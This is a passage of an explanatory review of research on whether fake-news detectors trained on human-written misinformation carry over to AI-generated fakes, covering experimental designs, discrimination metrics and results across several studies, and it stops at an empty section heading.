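# Do misinformation detectors trained on human-made fakes work on AI-generated ones?

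## Two kinds of fake and what it means for a detector to transfer

A misinformation detector is a program that estimates whether a news article, social media post or image is false or misleading. For most of the field's history, the fakes in the training data came from people, who invented rumours, doctored photographs, or posted old pictures with new, false captions. Generative models, which produce text or images on request, now make fakes too. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether detectors trained on human-made fakes also work on AI-generated ones.

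A human-crafted fake is false or misleading content that a person wrote, edited or put in a false context without a generative model. In an AI-synthesized fake, a generative model produced the text, the image or an edited region of the image. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media*, make much the same distinction. They point out that mostly separate research communities have studied the two kinds, with language researchers working on written rumours and computer vision researchers on synthetic media. A platform has to check posts for both kinds without knowing in advance which kind a post might be.

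### Building a learned detector

Detectors are trained and tested on labelled examples. In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), for example, Su, Cardie and Nakov took 4,084 fake and 4,084 true articles from GossipCop, a standard collection of celebrity news. They used 60 per cent for training, 20 per cent for validation (checking progress during training) and 20 per cent for the final test.

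They fine-tuned models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which had already learned a great deal about language from large bodies of text, by continuing the training on the labelled articles. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. Each article has a label y, which is 1 for fake and 0 for real. The model reads the article and outputs a number p between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the article is fake. The penalty (cross-entropy loss) is −log p if the article is fake and −log(1 − p) if it is real, so a confident wrong answer gets a much larger penalty than a hesitant one. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the total penalty.

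Detectors for images and captions follow the same plan. *NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021) started with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to match pictures with descriptions, and fine-tuned it to classify pairs of news photos and captions as genuine or falsified. During fine-tuning, the new classifying layer could change a hundred times faster than the layers beneath it, so the model kept most of what CLIP had learned.

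The trained detector gives each item a score, and someone has to choose a threshold above which an item counts as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more true items.

A detector trained this way doesn't look anything up, though other systems do compare claims with outside evidence or track how a story spreads and who shares it. It learns whatever features separate the two sets of examples. Some of these may be shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no bearing on whether an item is true. For example, if every fake in the training set were in capital letters, the detector could learn to label items as fake because they were in capitals.

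### Veracity and provenance

Veracity is whether an item is true, and provenance is who or what made it. The same kind of classifier can be trained to predict either one, depending on what the labels record. *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems* (Kumarage, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes detecting machine-written text as a yes-or-no classification in which 1 means AI-generated and 0 means human-written. If the labels meant "false" and "true" instead, the same code would train a fake-news detector, so it's easy to lose track of which kind of detector one has built.

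Crossing the two questions gives four classes of news, for which Su, Cardie and Nakov use two-letter names:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-written** | HR: a reporter's accurate account | HF: a story that somebody made up |
| **Machine-written** | MR: a model's faithful paraphrase of an accurate account | MF: a story that a model fabricated on request, or got wrong unasked |

*Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023) distinguishes intentional from unintentional generation. A user who innocently asks a chatbot for a piece of news may get invented dates, names and quotes, so an MF item can be "unasked", produced without anyone intending to deceive.

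Suppose a classifier that recognises machine writing without error is used as a fake-news detector. It would flag everything in the bottom row of the table, so every MR item would be a false alarm. It would flag nothing in the top row, so it would miss every HF item. Its answers would therefore match those of a perfect falsehood detector only if both MR and HF were empty.

Early work on machine-written news came close to assuming this. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) centred on Grover, a language model that could write a whole news article from a headline, a date and the name of an outlet. The same model also served as the detector, with a small added layer that took the model's internal state at the end of an article as input. To test it, Zellers and colleagues had Grover write article bodies from 10,000 real news items of April 2019, and combined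 these with 10,000 articles by people. They labelled the articles "Human" or "Machine". Nobody checked the generated sentences against the facts, so a passage that Grover happened to get right still counted as "neural fake news", the paper's term.

Su, Cardie and Nakov call this assumption arguably reasonable for a time when malicious actors were the most likely users of text generators, and *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) gives the same history. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that real news can be machine-generated too, pointing to websites that already published articles from templates. They also conceded that their detectors relied mainly on statistical features of the text and not on evidence.

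Within months, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) raised a sharper objection in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (stylometry is the measurement of writing style). They argued that once ordinary writers use language models, knowing that a model wrote a passage might not help anyone judge whether to trust it. They built what they describe as the first benchmark for machine-produced fake news with labels for truth. In one half, Grover answered questions about CNN stories. A simulated responsible user kept only the correct answers, and a simulated malicious user kept only the false ones. Grover wrote both sets, so detecting machine writing could not separate the true answers from the false ones.

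At least some published news now belongs in the MR cell. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a commercial AI-text detector over about 186,000 articles that American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector labelled 9.1 per cent of them as partly or wholly machine-written, and the share was among the highest in weather coverage. Some of these labels could be wrong, but the tool's reported false-alarm rate on news is far below 9 per cent.

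Whether a machine wrote an article is still some evidence of how accurate it is. Russell and colleagues also found hallucinated claims in 41 per cent of the articles labelled AI-generated, and articles flagged for AI use were 8.2 times as likely to contain such claims as those labelled human. Machine authorship can therefore be a reason to check an article, but a platform that treated it as proof of error would also take down many sound articles.

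### Measuring transfer

A detector transfers if it can still tell true from false on a kind of material it wasn't trained on. Forward transfer means training on human-crafted fakes and testing on AI-synthesized ones. In the table's terms, that means training on HR and HF, then testing on MF and preferably MR as well. Reverse transfer swaps the two kinds of fake, with AI-synthesized ones used for training and human-crafted ones for testing.

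In reverse transfer, if all the fakes in the training set are machine-written (MF) and all the true items are human-written (HR), any sign of machine writing predicts the label perfectly, so the detector can fit the training data without learning anything harder. Adding human-written fakes (HF) doesn't solve this, because every machine-written item in the training set is still fake. The training set needs machine-written true items (MR) so that machine writing no longer always means a fake.

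The choice of measure matters about as much. Overall accuracy combines the classes, so Su, Cardie and Nakov report class accuracy, which is the share of items in each of the four classes that the detector labels correctly. This is the share labeled fake for HF and MF, and the share labeled real for HR and MR.

Class accuracy on fakes alone can still mislead, since a detector that flags everything scores 100 per cent on them. The discrimination score J corrects for this:

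J = (share of fakes flagged) − (share of true items flagged)

A score of 0 means the detector cannot tell the two apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Statisticians call this score Youden's J, after W. J. Youden, who suggested it in 1950 as a summary of how well a diagnostic test performs. For machine-written news, J equals the class accuracy on MF plus the class accuracy on MR, minus 1.

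Suppose a detector flags 70 of 100 machine-written fakes and 10 of 100 machine-written true reports, so its J is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. After retraining, it flags 95 of the fakes but also 80 of the true reports, so its J falls to 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. It now catches more fakes but is much worse at telling them from true reports, because it has mostly learned to flag machine writing.

Suppose the owners had instead tested the new version on true reports written by people, and it had flagged only 5 of 100. They would have computed a J of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and been satisfied with the result. J depends on which true items are used, so a test of how well a detector separates true from false should use true items with the same provenance as the fakes.

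Su, Cardie and Nakov use a version of this reasoning as a diagnostic. If a detector responded only to machine authorship, it would flag MF and MR items at the same rate, so its accuracy on MR would be 1 minus its accuracy on MF, and J within the machine-written row would be 0. If J is above 0 in that row, the detector has picked up something that separates false from true machine-written articles, even if it is also biased against machine writing in general.

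J describes a detector at one threshold. Some studies instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector can have a good AUROC and a low J on new material if its scores still rank the items well but the old threshold no longer separates them well.

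### Where the line between human and AI blurs

The four classes are tidy, and actual content often isn't.

If a person writes a lie and a model then polishes it, Chen and Shu count the result as LLM-generated misinformation. Their taxonomy includes "paraphrase generation", in which a malicious user has a model reword a false passage to conceal who wrote it, and "rewriting generation", in which the user asks for a calmer and more convincing version with the same content. In *Decoupling Content and Expression*, Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025) ask separately whether a text's ideas and its wording came from a machine, which gives four types of text. They would class the polished lie as human content in machine expression.

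Bao and colleagues rate that type as low risk, arguing that machine wording mainly affects the reader's experience. That seems right for a student's essay but wrong for a lie, because their scale measures AI involvement rather than truth. Polishing a text changes its provenance but not whether it is true. If a model has rewritten the whole text, the result is an AI-synthesized fake under the definition given earlier, even though a human thought of the falsehood.

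There is no natural cut-off for how much AI rewriting turns a human-made fake into an AI-generated one. *MixDetect* (2026) treats AI editing as a matter of degree and estimates it word by word, multiplying how widely the edits spread through a text by how heavy they are. Light edits to every sentence can therefore score the same as a heavy rewrite of one paragraph, so the method also reports where the edits fall. A human-written fake in which AI corrected a few commas still counts as human-made for any practical purpose, but between that and a full rewrite, the label depends on where a researcher draws the line.

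A true report that a model has paraphrased is MR if we treat who wrote it and whether it is true as separate questions. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) observe in *Can Humans Tell?* that such a paraphrase is not misinformation, but a test that offers only "real" and "fake" treats it as if it were. Their study of human readers used one slider for whether a person or a machine wrote the text and another for whether it was legitimate or fake. Su, Cardie and Nakov made their MR articles by having ChatGPT reword real news, so the label "true" fits those articles only as far as ChatGPT kept the facts straight.

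The most awkward case is a genuine photograph that a program has matched with the wrong caption. Luo and colleagues produced such pairs in bulk from the archives of four news organisations. For a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake, one of their matching methods chose a photo of a highway wrecked by an earthquake in Chile. The photo and caption are both real but don't belong together, so a detector that examines only one of them can't find the mismatch.

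Li and colleagues, comparing existing datasets, list this one as AI-synthesized, presumably because software chose the pairs. But they also say that human-crafted misinformation often pairs misleading text with images from unrelated sources, which is what this dataset imitates. CLIP and the other matching tools compare images and captions without generating either, so the pairs contain no AI-generated text or images. Under the definitions used here, out-of-context pairs therefore belong with the human-crafted fakes. A study that classifies them as AI-generated may report transfer to AI-generated content when its test items contain none.

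Researchers who have tested detectors on both human-made and AI-generated fakes disagree about whether detection transfers. Some hold that detectors trained on human-made fakes also work on AI-generated ones, because false content has similar features whoever produces it. Others hold that AI-generated fakes evade these detectors, because generative models leave out the cues that reveal human-made fakes. A third group holds that many detectors respond to who or what made an item rather than to whether it is false, so a detector could catch most AI-generated fakes without being able to distinguish true items from false ones.

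## The case that detectors trained on human-written fakes carry over

If false stories share features no matter who writes them, a detector trained on human-written examples should also work to some extent on machine-written ones. The best evidence that it does comes from Su, Cardie and Nakov, who trained detectors only on human-written news and tested them on all four classes.

### How the test worked

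The training articles came from GossipCop++, a version of the GossipCop celebrity news collection that keeps only articles with a title and a description. The test set had about 817 articles in each class except human-written true news (HR), which had twice as many.

The researchers generated all the machine-written articles with ChatGPT as it stood in 2023, using a method called Structured Mimicry Prompting. According to Ali, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of Human and Machine-Authored Fake News in Urdu*, the model takes the title and body of an existing article and writes a similar one. The aim was to remove the tell-tale structure of machine-written news, so that a detector would have to rely on the content.

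The researchers used PolitiFact++, a small set of political news, as a second domain. It has 97 human-written fakes and 97 machine-written ones, and none of its articles went into training.

They fine-tuned five related models (BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, ALBERT and DeBERTa), each in a base and a large size. They trained each of the ten repeatedly, raising the machine-written share of the training fakes from 0 to 100 per cent. The 0 per cent versions, trained only on human-written fakes and human-written true news, test whether such detectors work on machine-written fakes.

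### Results with human-written training data

RoBERTa-large labelled 83.71 per cent of HR articles correctly, 79.93 per cent of MR, 77.85 per cent of HF and 85.43 per cent of MF. The discrimination scores follow directly:

- human-written news: J = 0.7785 + 0.8371 − 1 ≈ 0.62
- machine-written news: J = 0.8543 + 0.7993 − 1 ≈ 0.65

With this many test articles, each score has a margin of error of about 0.04, so the difference between them could be due to chance. But a detector trained without machine-written text separated ChatGPT's true articles from its false ones as well as it separated the human-written ones.

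The other nine detectors did much the same on GossipCop++:

| Detector | HF caught | MF caught | J, human-written | J, machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 78% | 85% | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| BERT-large | 73% | 69% | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| ELECTRA-large | 70% | 76% | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| ALBERT-large | 59% | 68% | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| DeBERTa-large | 71% | 78% | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| RoBERTa-base | 70% | 78% | 0.56 | 0.65 |
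| BERT-base | 63% | 79% | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| ELECTRA-base | 64% | 81% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| ALBERT-base | 67% | 58% | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| DeBERTa-base | 70% | 78% | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Eight of the ten detectors, all except BERT-large and ALBERT-base, caught a larger share of the machine-written fakes than of the human-written ones. BERT-large also raised fewer false alarms on machine-written news, so only ALBERT-base had a lower J there.

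These ten detectors caught a larger share of machine-written fakes than of human-written ones, but they wrongly flagged true articles at almost the same rate, on average 15.7 per cent of ChatGPT's and 15.6 per cent of those by people. This suggests that ChatGPT's fakes were easier to tell from its true articles than human fakes were from true articles by people. Su, Cardie and Nakov instead attribute the higher detection rate to a bias in the detectors, which they had found in earlier work. That explanation fits these results poorly, because if the detectors were simply biased against machine writing, they would also have flagged more of ChatGPT's true articles.

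### Why training on machine-written fakes fails

Detectors trained on machine-written fakes transferred poorly to human-written ones. When trained on machine-written fakes and human-written true news, all ten detectors flagged at least 99 per cent of the machine-written fakes in the test set, but only between 1 and 19 per cent of the human-written fakes. Their J on human-written news was between 0.00 and 0.14.

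Much of this comes from the shortcut described earlier, in which a detector can predict the label from signs of machine writing alone. The detectors then labeled human-written fakes as real because a human had written them. Training only on human-written text offers no such shortcut, since humans wrote both the real and the fake examples.

But the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. Su, Cardie and Nakov also trained detectors only on machine-written news, both true and false, so authorship could not predict whether an article was fake, just as in the human-only condition. Those detectors did better on human-written fakes, catching between 5 and 47 per cent, but their J on human-written news was only 0.03 to 0.30. Detectors trained only on human-written news had a J of 0.45 to 0.68 on machine-written news.

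So some of the asymmetry has another cause. The researchers suggest that truth and falsehood may be easier to tell apart in machine-written articles than in human-written ones. A detector trained on human-written articles could then handle the easier machine-written ones, while a detector trained on machine-written articles might never need to learn the subtler features. Regularities in ChatGPT's fakes, such as their length, could make them even easier to detect. The variety of the training data may also contribute, because many people wrote the human fakes in many styles, while one model wrote all the machine fakes from one family of prompts. Classifiers usually transfer better from varied examples to narrow ones than the other way round.

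Neither account has been tested directly. Nakov said in *Facts and fabrications* (2024), an article from MBZUAI, the university where he works, that researchers know which training works but that how the detectors classify text "is not very explainable".

The practical advice is to train detectors on human-written real and fake news when the share of incoming material that is machine-written is unknown. Platforms normally don't know that share, and it will keep changing as models and habits change. This advice was a change from earlier in 2023, when Su, Zhuo and colleagues stressed the need to add machine-written fakes to the training data, arguing that detectors trained on traditional datasets might miss the nuances of generated text.

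Su, Cardie and Nakov limit the advice to news from the same domain as the training data. For a detector that will be used on other domains, they recommend adding some machine-written articles to the training data, because this narrowed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar domains in their tests.

### Political news instead of celebrity gossip

PolitiFact++ was much harder. Detectors trained on human-written fakes caught between 57 and 79 per cent of its machine-written ones, so the claim that they carry over holds there in a weaker form. Their performance on human-written news, however, collapsed.

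RoBERTa-large is the extreme case. It flagged 62 per cent of the human-written political fakes and 69 per cent of the human-written true articles, for a J of about −0.07, which is no better than chance. On the machine-written political news, its J was about 0.53.

Averaging J over all ten detectors gives the general pattern:

| Test set | Human-written news | Machine-written news |
|---|---|---|
| GossipCop++ (celebrity news, as in training) | 0.53 | 0.59 |
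| PolitiFact++ (political news) | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The average rose slightly when machines instead of people wrote the celebrity news, but fell by about 0.35 when the topic changed from celebrity to political news and people wrote both. Taken at face value, these results mean that changing the domain hurt detection far more than changing the kind of author.

The sample is small, but the gap of about 0.6 between RoBERTa-large's two political scores is too large to be luck. With 97 fakes in a class, the margin of error on each score is about 0.12, so the model's score on human-written political news is indistinguishable from zero. The averages in the table are less reliable than averages over ten detectors might seem, because all ten judged the same few articles. The individual scores on human-written political news also ranged widely, from −0.07 to 0.44 for DeBERTa-base.

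A bigger worry is that the human-written true articles in PolitiFact++ are about ten times as long as the human-written fakes, whereas the two are close in length in GossipCop++. Detectors of this type can process only a few hundred words at a time, so they miss most of a very long article. The collapse may therefore have more to do with a few very long articles than with politics. ChatGPT's versions were shorter and more uniform in length, which could be why results on the machine-written articles held up. If so, we can conclude that changing the dataset hurt performance more than changing the author did, but not which feature of the dataset was responsible.

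Other work makes it plausible that a detector trained on one set of claims can work on another. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) looks for a direction in a language model's internal activations that corresponds to falsehood and uses it to classify claims. When the researchers extracted this direction from one collection of fact-checked claims and applied it to another, accuracy fell by up to 20 per cent relative to the original collection. Between two of the collections, which consist of bare statements with balanced labels, the loss was 5 to 10 per cent. Larger models tended to lose less.

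Detectors of machine writing show a similar result, though they judge whether a machine wrote a text, not whether it is true. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) took detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers to one set of questions and tested them on text from five open models. On the same set of questions, a RoBERTa detector kept an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.993 across all five models. On a different set, a DeBERTa detector fell to between 0.499 and 0.607, which is close to guessing, again across all five. The drop also depended on the detector, since an ELECTRA detector still scored at least 0.910 on the new questions.

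### One generator and borrowed stories

The positive result rests on a single generator from 2023, which is its clearest limit. A current model might write fakes with fewer of the features the detectors relied on. Su, Cardie and Nakov acknowledge that their dataset may be too narrow for definite conclusions and call for one that covers several generators, languages and news domains.

ChatGPT wrote its fakes using Structured Mimicry Prompting, which starts from an existing article, so each one has the same subject as a human-written fake and probably much of the same story. If the human-written fakes in GossipCop++ disproportionately cover certain celebrities or kinds of rumour, ChatGPT's versions will too. A detector could then succeed by recognising the subject, without learning what false news looks like in general. The overlap could be even closer if a human-written fake was in the training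 data and ChatGPT's version of the same story was in the test set.

Plenty of real AI-written misinformation probably begins with a rumour that a person started, so a detector that can recognise the rumour after ChatGPT has rewritten it is still useful. But we can't tell from the experiment how the same detector would do on a story that a model made up by itself.

This result may not hold against a determined adversary, because ChatGPT was not instructed to avoid detection here. Nakov told MBZUAI that anyone who knows how detection works can give a generator such instructions.

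### Later tests

No published study appears to have repeated the whole four-class design with a generator from 2025 or 2026. The closest later experiments give mixed results.

In the most favourable study, *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) had three models paraphrase a dataset of about 10,500 true and false items on COVID-19, so the test includes machine-written true news. A BERT detector scored 93.0 per cent accuracy on the human-written originals, 92.2 per cent on GPT's paraphrases, 90.2 per cent on Llama's and 87.7 per cent on those from Pegasus, an older paraphrasing model. Across all 17 detectors, GPT's paraphrasing lowered accuracy by between 0.8 and 4.9 percentage points.

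Das and Dodge present these numbers as bad news because every detector did worse on paraphrased text, but the loss on GPT's paraphrases is small. With nearly equal numbers of true and false items, 92.2 per cent accuracy corresponds to a J of roughly 0.84, against 0.86 on the originals. Das and Dodge describe measuring "the same set of detectors" on both versions, which sounds like forward transfer. But they may have retrained each type of detector on the paraphrases, in which case the numbers would be weak evidence about transfer.

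The results on their second dataset, LIAR, don't support either side. Detectors had to sort politicians' statements into six grades of truthfulness, and their accuracy was between 21 and 28 per cent whether a human or an AI wrote the text. Always guessing the most common grade would be right about 21 per cent of the time.

Mehdiyev (2026), in *Vulnerability of Fake News Detectors under Flagship LLM Laundering*, used newer generators. The detectors were trained only on human-written political news from 2016 and 2017. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each rewrote 1,000 of the fakes in a different style, with instructions to keep the false claim. A panel of three AI judges checked whether the rewrites kept the claim, which left 906 stories whose claims all three models had preserved.

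Mehdiyev reports F1, which combines the share of fakes that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Each detector had a different result against its most damaging generator:

- A simple classifier that weighs individual words (a linear support vector machine) still scored 0.936, with GPT-4o as its worst case.
- RoBERTa-large fell to 0.857 on Gemini's rewrites.
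- DeBERTa-large fell from 0.985 to 0.738 on Claude's.

If DeBERTa-large raised no more false alarms than before, its F1 of 0.738 means it still caught about six in ten of Claude's rewrites, though that is a serious loss. The word-based classifier's score is probably the best evidence so far that forward transfer can hold up with newer models. But Mehdiyev's generators rewrote only the fakes, so the experiment can't show whether the detectors would have labeled a true story in Claude's style as true.

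The strongest contradicting evidence comes from *MegaFake* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2024), which used the same two source collections, GossipCop and PolitiFact, with GLM and Llama as generators. Detectors trained on human-written GossipCop articles were between 40 and 49 per cent accurate on the machine-written versions. RoBERTa-base correctly classified 39 per cent of the fakes and 58 per cent of the legitimate articles, a J of about −0.03, compared with 0.65 for Su, Cardie and Nakov's RoBERTa-base. On PolitiFact, accuracy was between 48 and 61 per cent.

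A large part of the disagreement probably lies in what counts as fake. In MegaFake, Wang and colleagues include true stories that a model has retold in a sensational or emotional tone, under instructions not to change the content. They also include new articles that a model writes from a short message, even when the message comes from legitimate news. A detector that correctly judged whether each story was true would be marked wrong on many of these items. Low scores on MegaFake are therefore weak evidence that the ability to detect false stories fails to carry over to AI-written text, although they do show how badly a detector can perform when both the author and the definition of a fake change.

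*MegaFake* does agree that transfer in the reverse direction, from machine-written to human-written news, is poor. Detectors trained on its machine-written articles scored only 46 to 52 per cent on the original GossipCop news. On PolitiFact, its three fine-tuned large language models caught fewer than 1 per cent of the human-written fakes.

*Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News* (2024) also challenges the advice to train on human-written fakes. It found that detectors often classified machine-written fakes as real, and that every detector improved when the researchers left human-written fakes out of the training data. The two findings may be compatible. If the true articles in that test were mostly human-written, removing the human-written fakes would have let the detectors use machine writing as a sign of falsehood. Their scores would then have risen for the same reason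 that Su, Cardie and Nakov's detectors caught 99 per cent of ChatGPT's fakes and almost none of the human ones.

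## The case that AI-written fakes escape detectors

A detector trained on human-written fakes may have learned their style more than their claims. If so, a language model that states the same falsehood in calm, tidy prose removes most of the signals the detector relies on. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* treats it as established that methods built for human-written fakes do much worse on machine-written ones. Most of the experiments behind this view find a drop in performance, ranging from less than one percentage point to more than a third of a detector's score. Several also tested language models as detectors without training them on fake news, and those tests don't measure whether training on human-written fakes transfers to AI-written ones.

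### A COVID-19 detector on the same claims

In an early and fairly direct test, *Synthetic Lies* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ran an existing detector on human-written and AI-written misinformation about COVID-19.

The researchers started from 12,408 false items that others had collected, almost all from 2020, when few people could have used a capable text generator. They sorted these into five topics, picked the 50 most typical items in each, and reduced each of the 250 to a short summary of its story, purpose and any evidence it cited. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, wrote one news item and one social media post from each summary. The resulting 500 items repeated the human claims but could carry over little of the original wording.

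The detector, CT-BERT, is a version of BERT with extra training on tweets about the pandemic. It had won a 2021 competition among 166 teams with an F1 of 0.987. Zhou and colleagues ran it on the 500 AI-written items and on 500 human-written ones, none of which were in its training data. CT-BERT detected 498 of the human-written fakes (99.6 per cent) and 473 of the AI-written ones (94.6 per cent).

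The detector missed 27 AI-written fakes and only 2 human-written ones. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the AI-written items coming in pairs from the same 250 summaries. But the detector still caught about 19 in 20 of the AI-written fakes, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that existing models could help against AI-written misinformation.

The 27 misses fit the idea that calm writing gets past the detector. Many read like official announcements, and 21 mentioned an authority such as a government or the World Health Organization. However, some of GPT-3's output wasn't really misinformation. Given a claim that sunlight and hot drinks neutralise the virus, it wrote a post that mentioned the belief as an example of misinformation in circulation and recommended washing hands and wearing a mask. In a few other cases, its output explicitly questioned the claim.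 A detector that didn't flag such an item could be correct but still be marked wrong, and with only 27 misses, a handful of these would make up a noticeable part of the drop.

All 1,000 test items were labeled "false", so no flagged item could count as a false positive. Precision (the share of flagged items that were labeled false) was therefore bound to be 1.00, and we can't compute a discrimination score J. CT-BERT's competition result suggests that it didn't flag everything people wrote about COVID-19, but nobody tested it on true posts by GPT-3.

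### How hard the fakes are for people and for language models

Zhou and colleagues also checked 120 pairs of items against journalists' advice for judging information. Of the AI-written versions, 19 per cent acknowledged uncertainty or other explanations, compared with 1 per cent of the human-written ones, and 28 per cent gave reasons to trust their sources, compared with 14 per cent. A reader who used the advice as a checklist might therefore trust the AI-written versions more.

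Chen and Shu tested readers directly, along with language models acting as detectors. Their dataset, LLMFake, contains several types of generated misinformation:

- Hallucinated news, where the user wants an ordinary news item and the model invents details.
- Misinformation that a model writes on request, with or without a specified topic and type.
- New versions of an existing human-written fake, which the model rewords, rewrites in a more serious tone, or expands from its opening sentences into a full story.
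- True articles that a model has made false, for example by omitting facts or adding unsupported claims.

The human-written fakes came from PolitiFact, GossipCop and CoAID, a collection of COVID-19 health misinformation. ChatGPT and six open models each produced the three kinds of new version for 587 of these fakes, for a total of about 12,300 items.

For the human test, Chen and Shu recruited ten people through an online marketplace for small tasks and asked them to label ChatGPT's items and human-written fakes as factual or nonfactual by impression alone. The participants recognised 40.7 per cent of the human-written fakes and 38.4 per cent of those ChatGPT had simply reworded, which is no clear difference. They recognised only 24.2 per cent of the fakes it had rewritten and 21.4 per cent of those it had expanded.

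Hallucinated news was the hardest type to detect, at 9.6 per cent. GPT-4 recognised 10 per cent of it and GPT-3.5 none. If a plausible report gives the wrong date or quotes a person who doesn't exist, nothing in the text reveals the error, so a reader would have to look it up. A deceptive style probably has little to do with the difficulty. A human reporter's honest mistake would be just as hard to spot, but the test had no human-written items of that kind for comparison.

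The ten readers also believed most of the human-written fakes. Random guessing would have caught half, so as a group they leaned towards calling things factual, though one recognised 56 per cent of the fakes and another only 29 per cent.

The detectors in the second test were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. Each gave its verdict either directly or after reasoning step by step. GPT-4 with reasoning was the best of them on the human-written fakes from PolitiFact and CoAID, though the smaller Llama 2 did better on GossipCop. GPT-4 with reasoning recognised these shares of the fakes:

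| Source of the fakes | Human-written | Reworded by ChatGPT | Rewritten | Expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 62.6% | 56.0% | 53.6% | 41.6% |
| GossipCop | 26.3% | 30.0% | 25.0% | 25.7% |
| CoAID | 81.0% | 82.2% | 73.3% | 52.7% |

Across all the detectors, the share of fakes recognised fell in 58 of the 72 such comparisons for ChatGPT's versions and rose in the other 14. On PolitiFact it fell every time. On GossipCop the share was often so low for human-written fakes that it had little room to fall. GPT-4 without step-by-step reasoning, for example, recognised only 3.8 per cent of the human-written celebrity fakes.

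Chen and Shu describe these fakes as having the same meaning as the originals, so that only style could explain the difference. They support this with examples and a plot of embeddings (lists of numbers that a model uses to represent a text's meaning), in which most of the AI-written fakes overlap with the human ones. They didn't check that each false claim had survived. The assumption is weakest for the expanded stories, because the model was given only the opening sentences and generated the rest. If it left out something absurd from later in the original, the new version would be easier to believe because of its content. Expansion also produced GPT-4's largest losses on PolitiFact and CoAID.

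LLMFake contains no true items either, because Chen and Shu say they wanted to compare how hard two kinds of fake are to detect. It therefore measures missed fakes but not false alarms. GPT-4 caught 62.6 per cent of the original PolitiFact fakes and 53.6 per cent of the rewritten ones. If it also wrongly flagged 20 per cent of true articles before a similar rewrite and 11 per cent after, J would be about 0.43 in both cases. GPT-4 would then be less likely to flag rewritten articles, whether true or false, but no worse at telling them apart.

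Chen and Shu also did not test whether training on human-written fakes transfers to AI-written ones, because nobody had fine-tuned GPT-4 or Llama 2 on labelled human-written fakes. They deliberately left out trained detectors such as BERT, arguing that these would be impractical because reliable labels for AI-written fakes are hard to get and the fakes can be generated in many ways. Later papers sometimes don't make the distinction between trained detectors and prompted models clear. Mehdiyev, for instance, cites the result as a loss of about 10 to 20 F1 points on standard detectors, but Chen and Shu measured the share of fakes that prompted models caught.

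### Prompted models on true and false items

*Can LLMs identify the Disinformation they create?* (Nichani, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) added the missing true items. The study used 400 true and 400 false posts about COVID-19. Two small models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each rephrased the posts in two ways. People reviewed the rephrased posts and kept only those without new factual errors. The same two models then judged the originals and all four rephrased sets.

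Gemini's accuracy fell from 0.72 on the original posts to between 0.61 and 0.68 on the rephrased ones. With equal numbers of true and false items, J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so it fell from 0.44 to between 0.22 and 0.36. Gemini detected about half of the original fakes, but its scores imply that it detected only 23 to 38 per cent of the rephrased ones. It had flagged just 5 per cent of the original true posts, so a drop in false alarms could not offset the additional missed fakes.

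Llama started with a low J of 0.20, which fell to between 0.08 and 0.12 on three of the four sets. The accuracy of 0.67 reported for the fourth must be a mistake, because it is mathematically incompatible with the F1 of 0.32 beside it.

This is better evidence than LLMFake for a real loss of ability to tell true posts from false ones, since rephrasing affected both. But it covers only two small models, which weren't trained for the task and couldn't look anything up.

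A more recent experiment suggests that machine authorship may not be the cause. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) prompted three small open models to judge news from the PolitiFact, GossipCop and LUN collections. GPT-3.5 had rewritten both the true and the false articles in various tones.

When the new tone was neutral or objective, the detectors' performance changed little. Their accuracy rose by about 2 per cent on GossipCop, and across all the datasets their confidence matched their accuracy about as well as before. When the new tone was sensational or emotional, accuracy fell to between 58 and 83 per cent of its original level. GPT-3.5 wrote both sets, so something about the sensational versions, most likely their tone, caused the drop.

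Singh and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which GPT-3.5 rewrote fakes in the style of CNN or *The New York Times* and true articles in the style of tabloids. Average accuracy dropped to between 56 and 69 per cent of its original level, while the models' confidence stayed the same. In the worst version of the test, the models did worse than guessing on every dataset.

But those errors may not all be fakes that escaped detection. Singh and colleagues suggest that sensational writing makes every article look fake, which would cause false alarms on true news, and they didn't report errors on true and false articles separately. They also caution that sensational text may be unfamiliar to these models, which would make them less accurate on any task.

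None of these tests used a frontier model from 2026, so they don't show how well the best current systems would do. Better test material is starting to appear. *Beyond Belief* (2026) pairs AI-generated false narratives with reworded versions of genuine guidance from public agencies, and its method includes an audit of whether the narratives are actually false.

### What rewriting costs trained detectors

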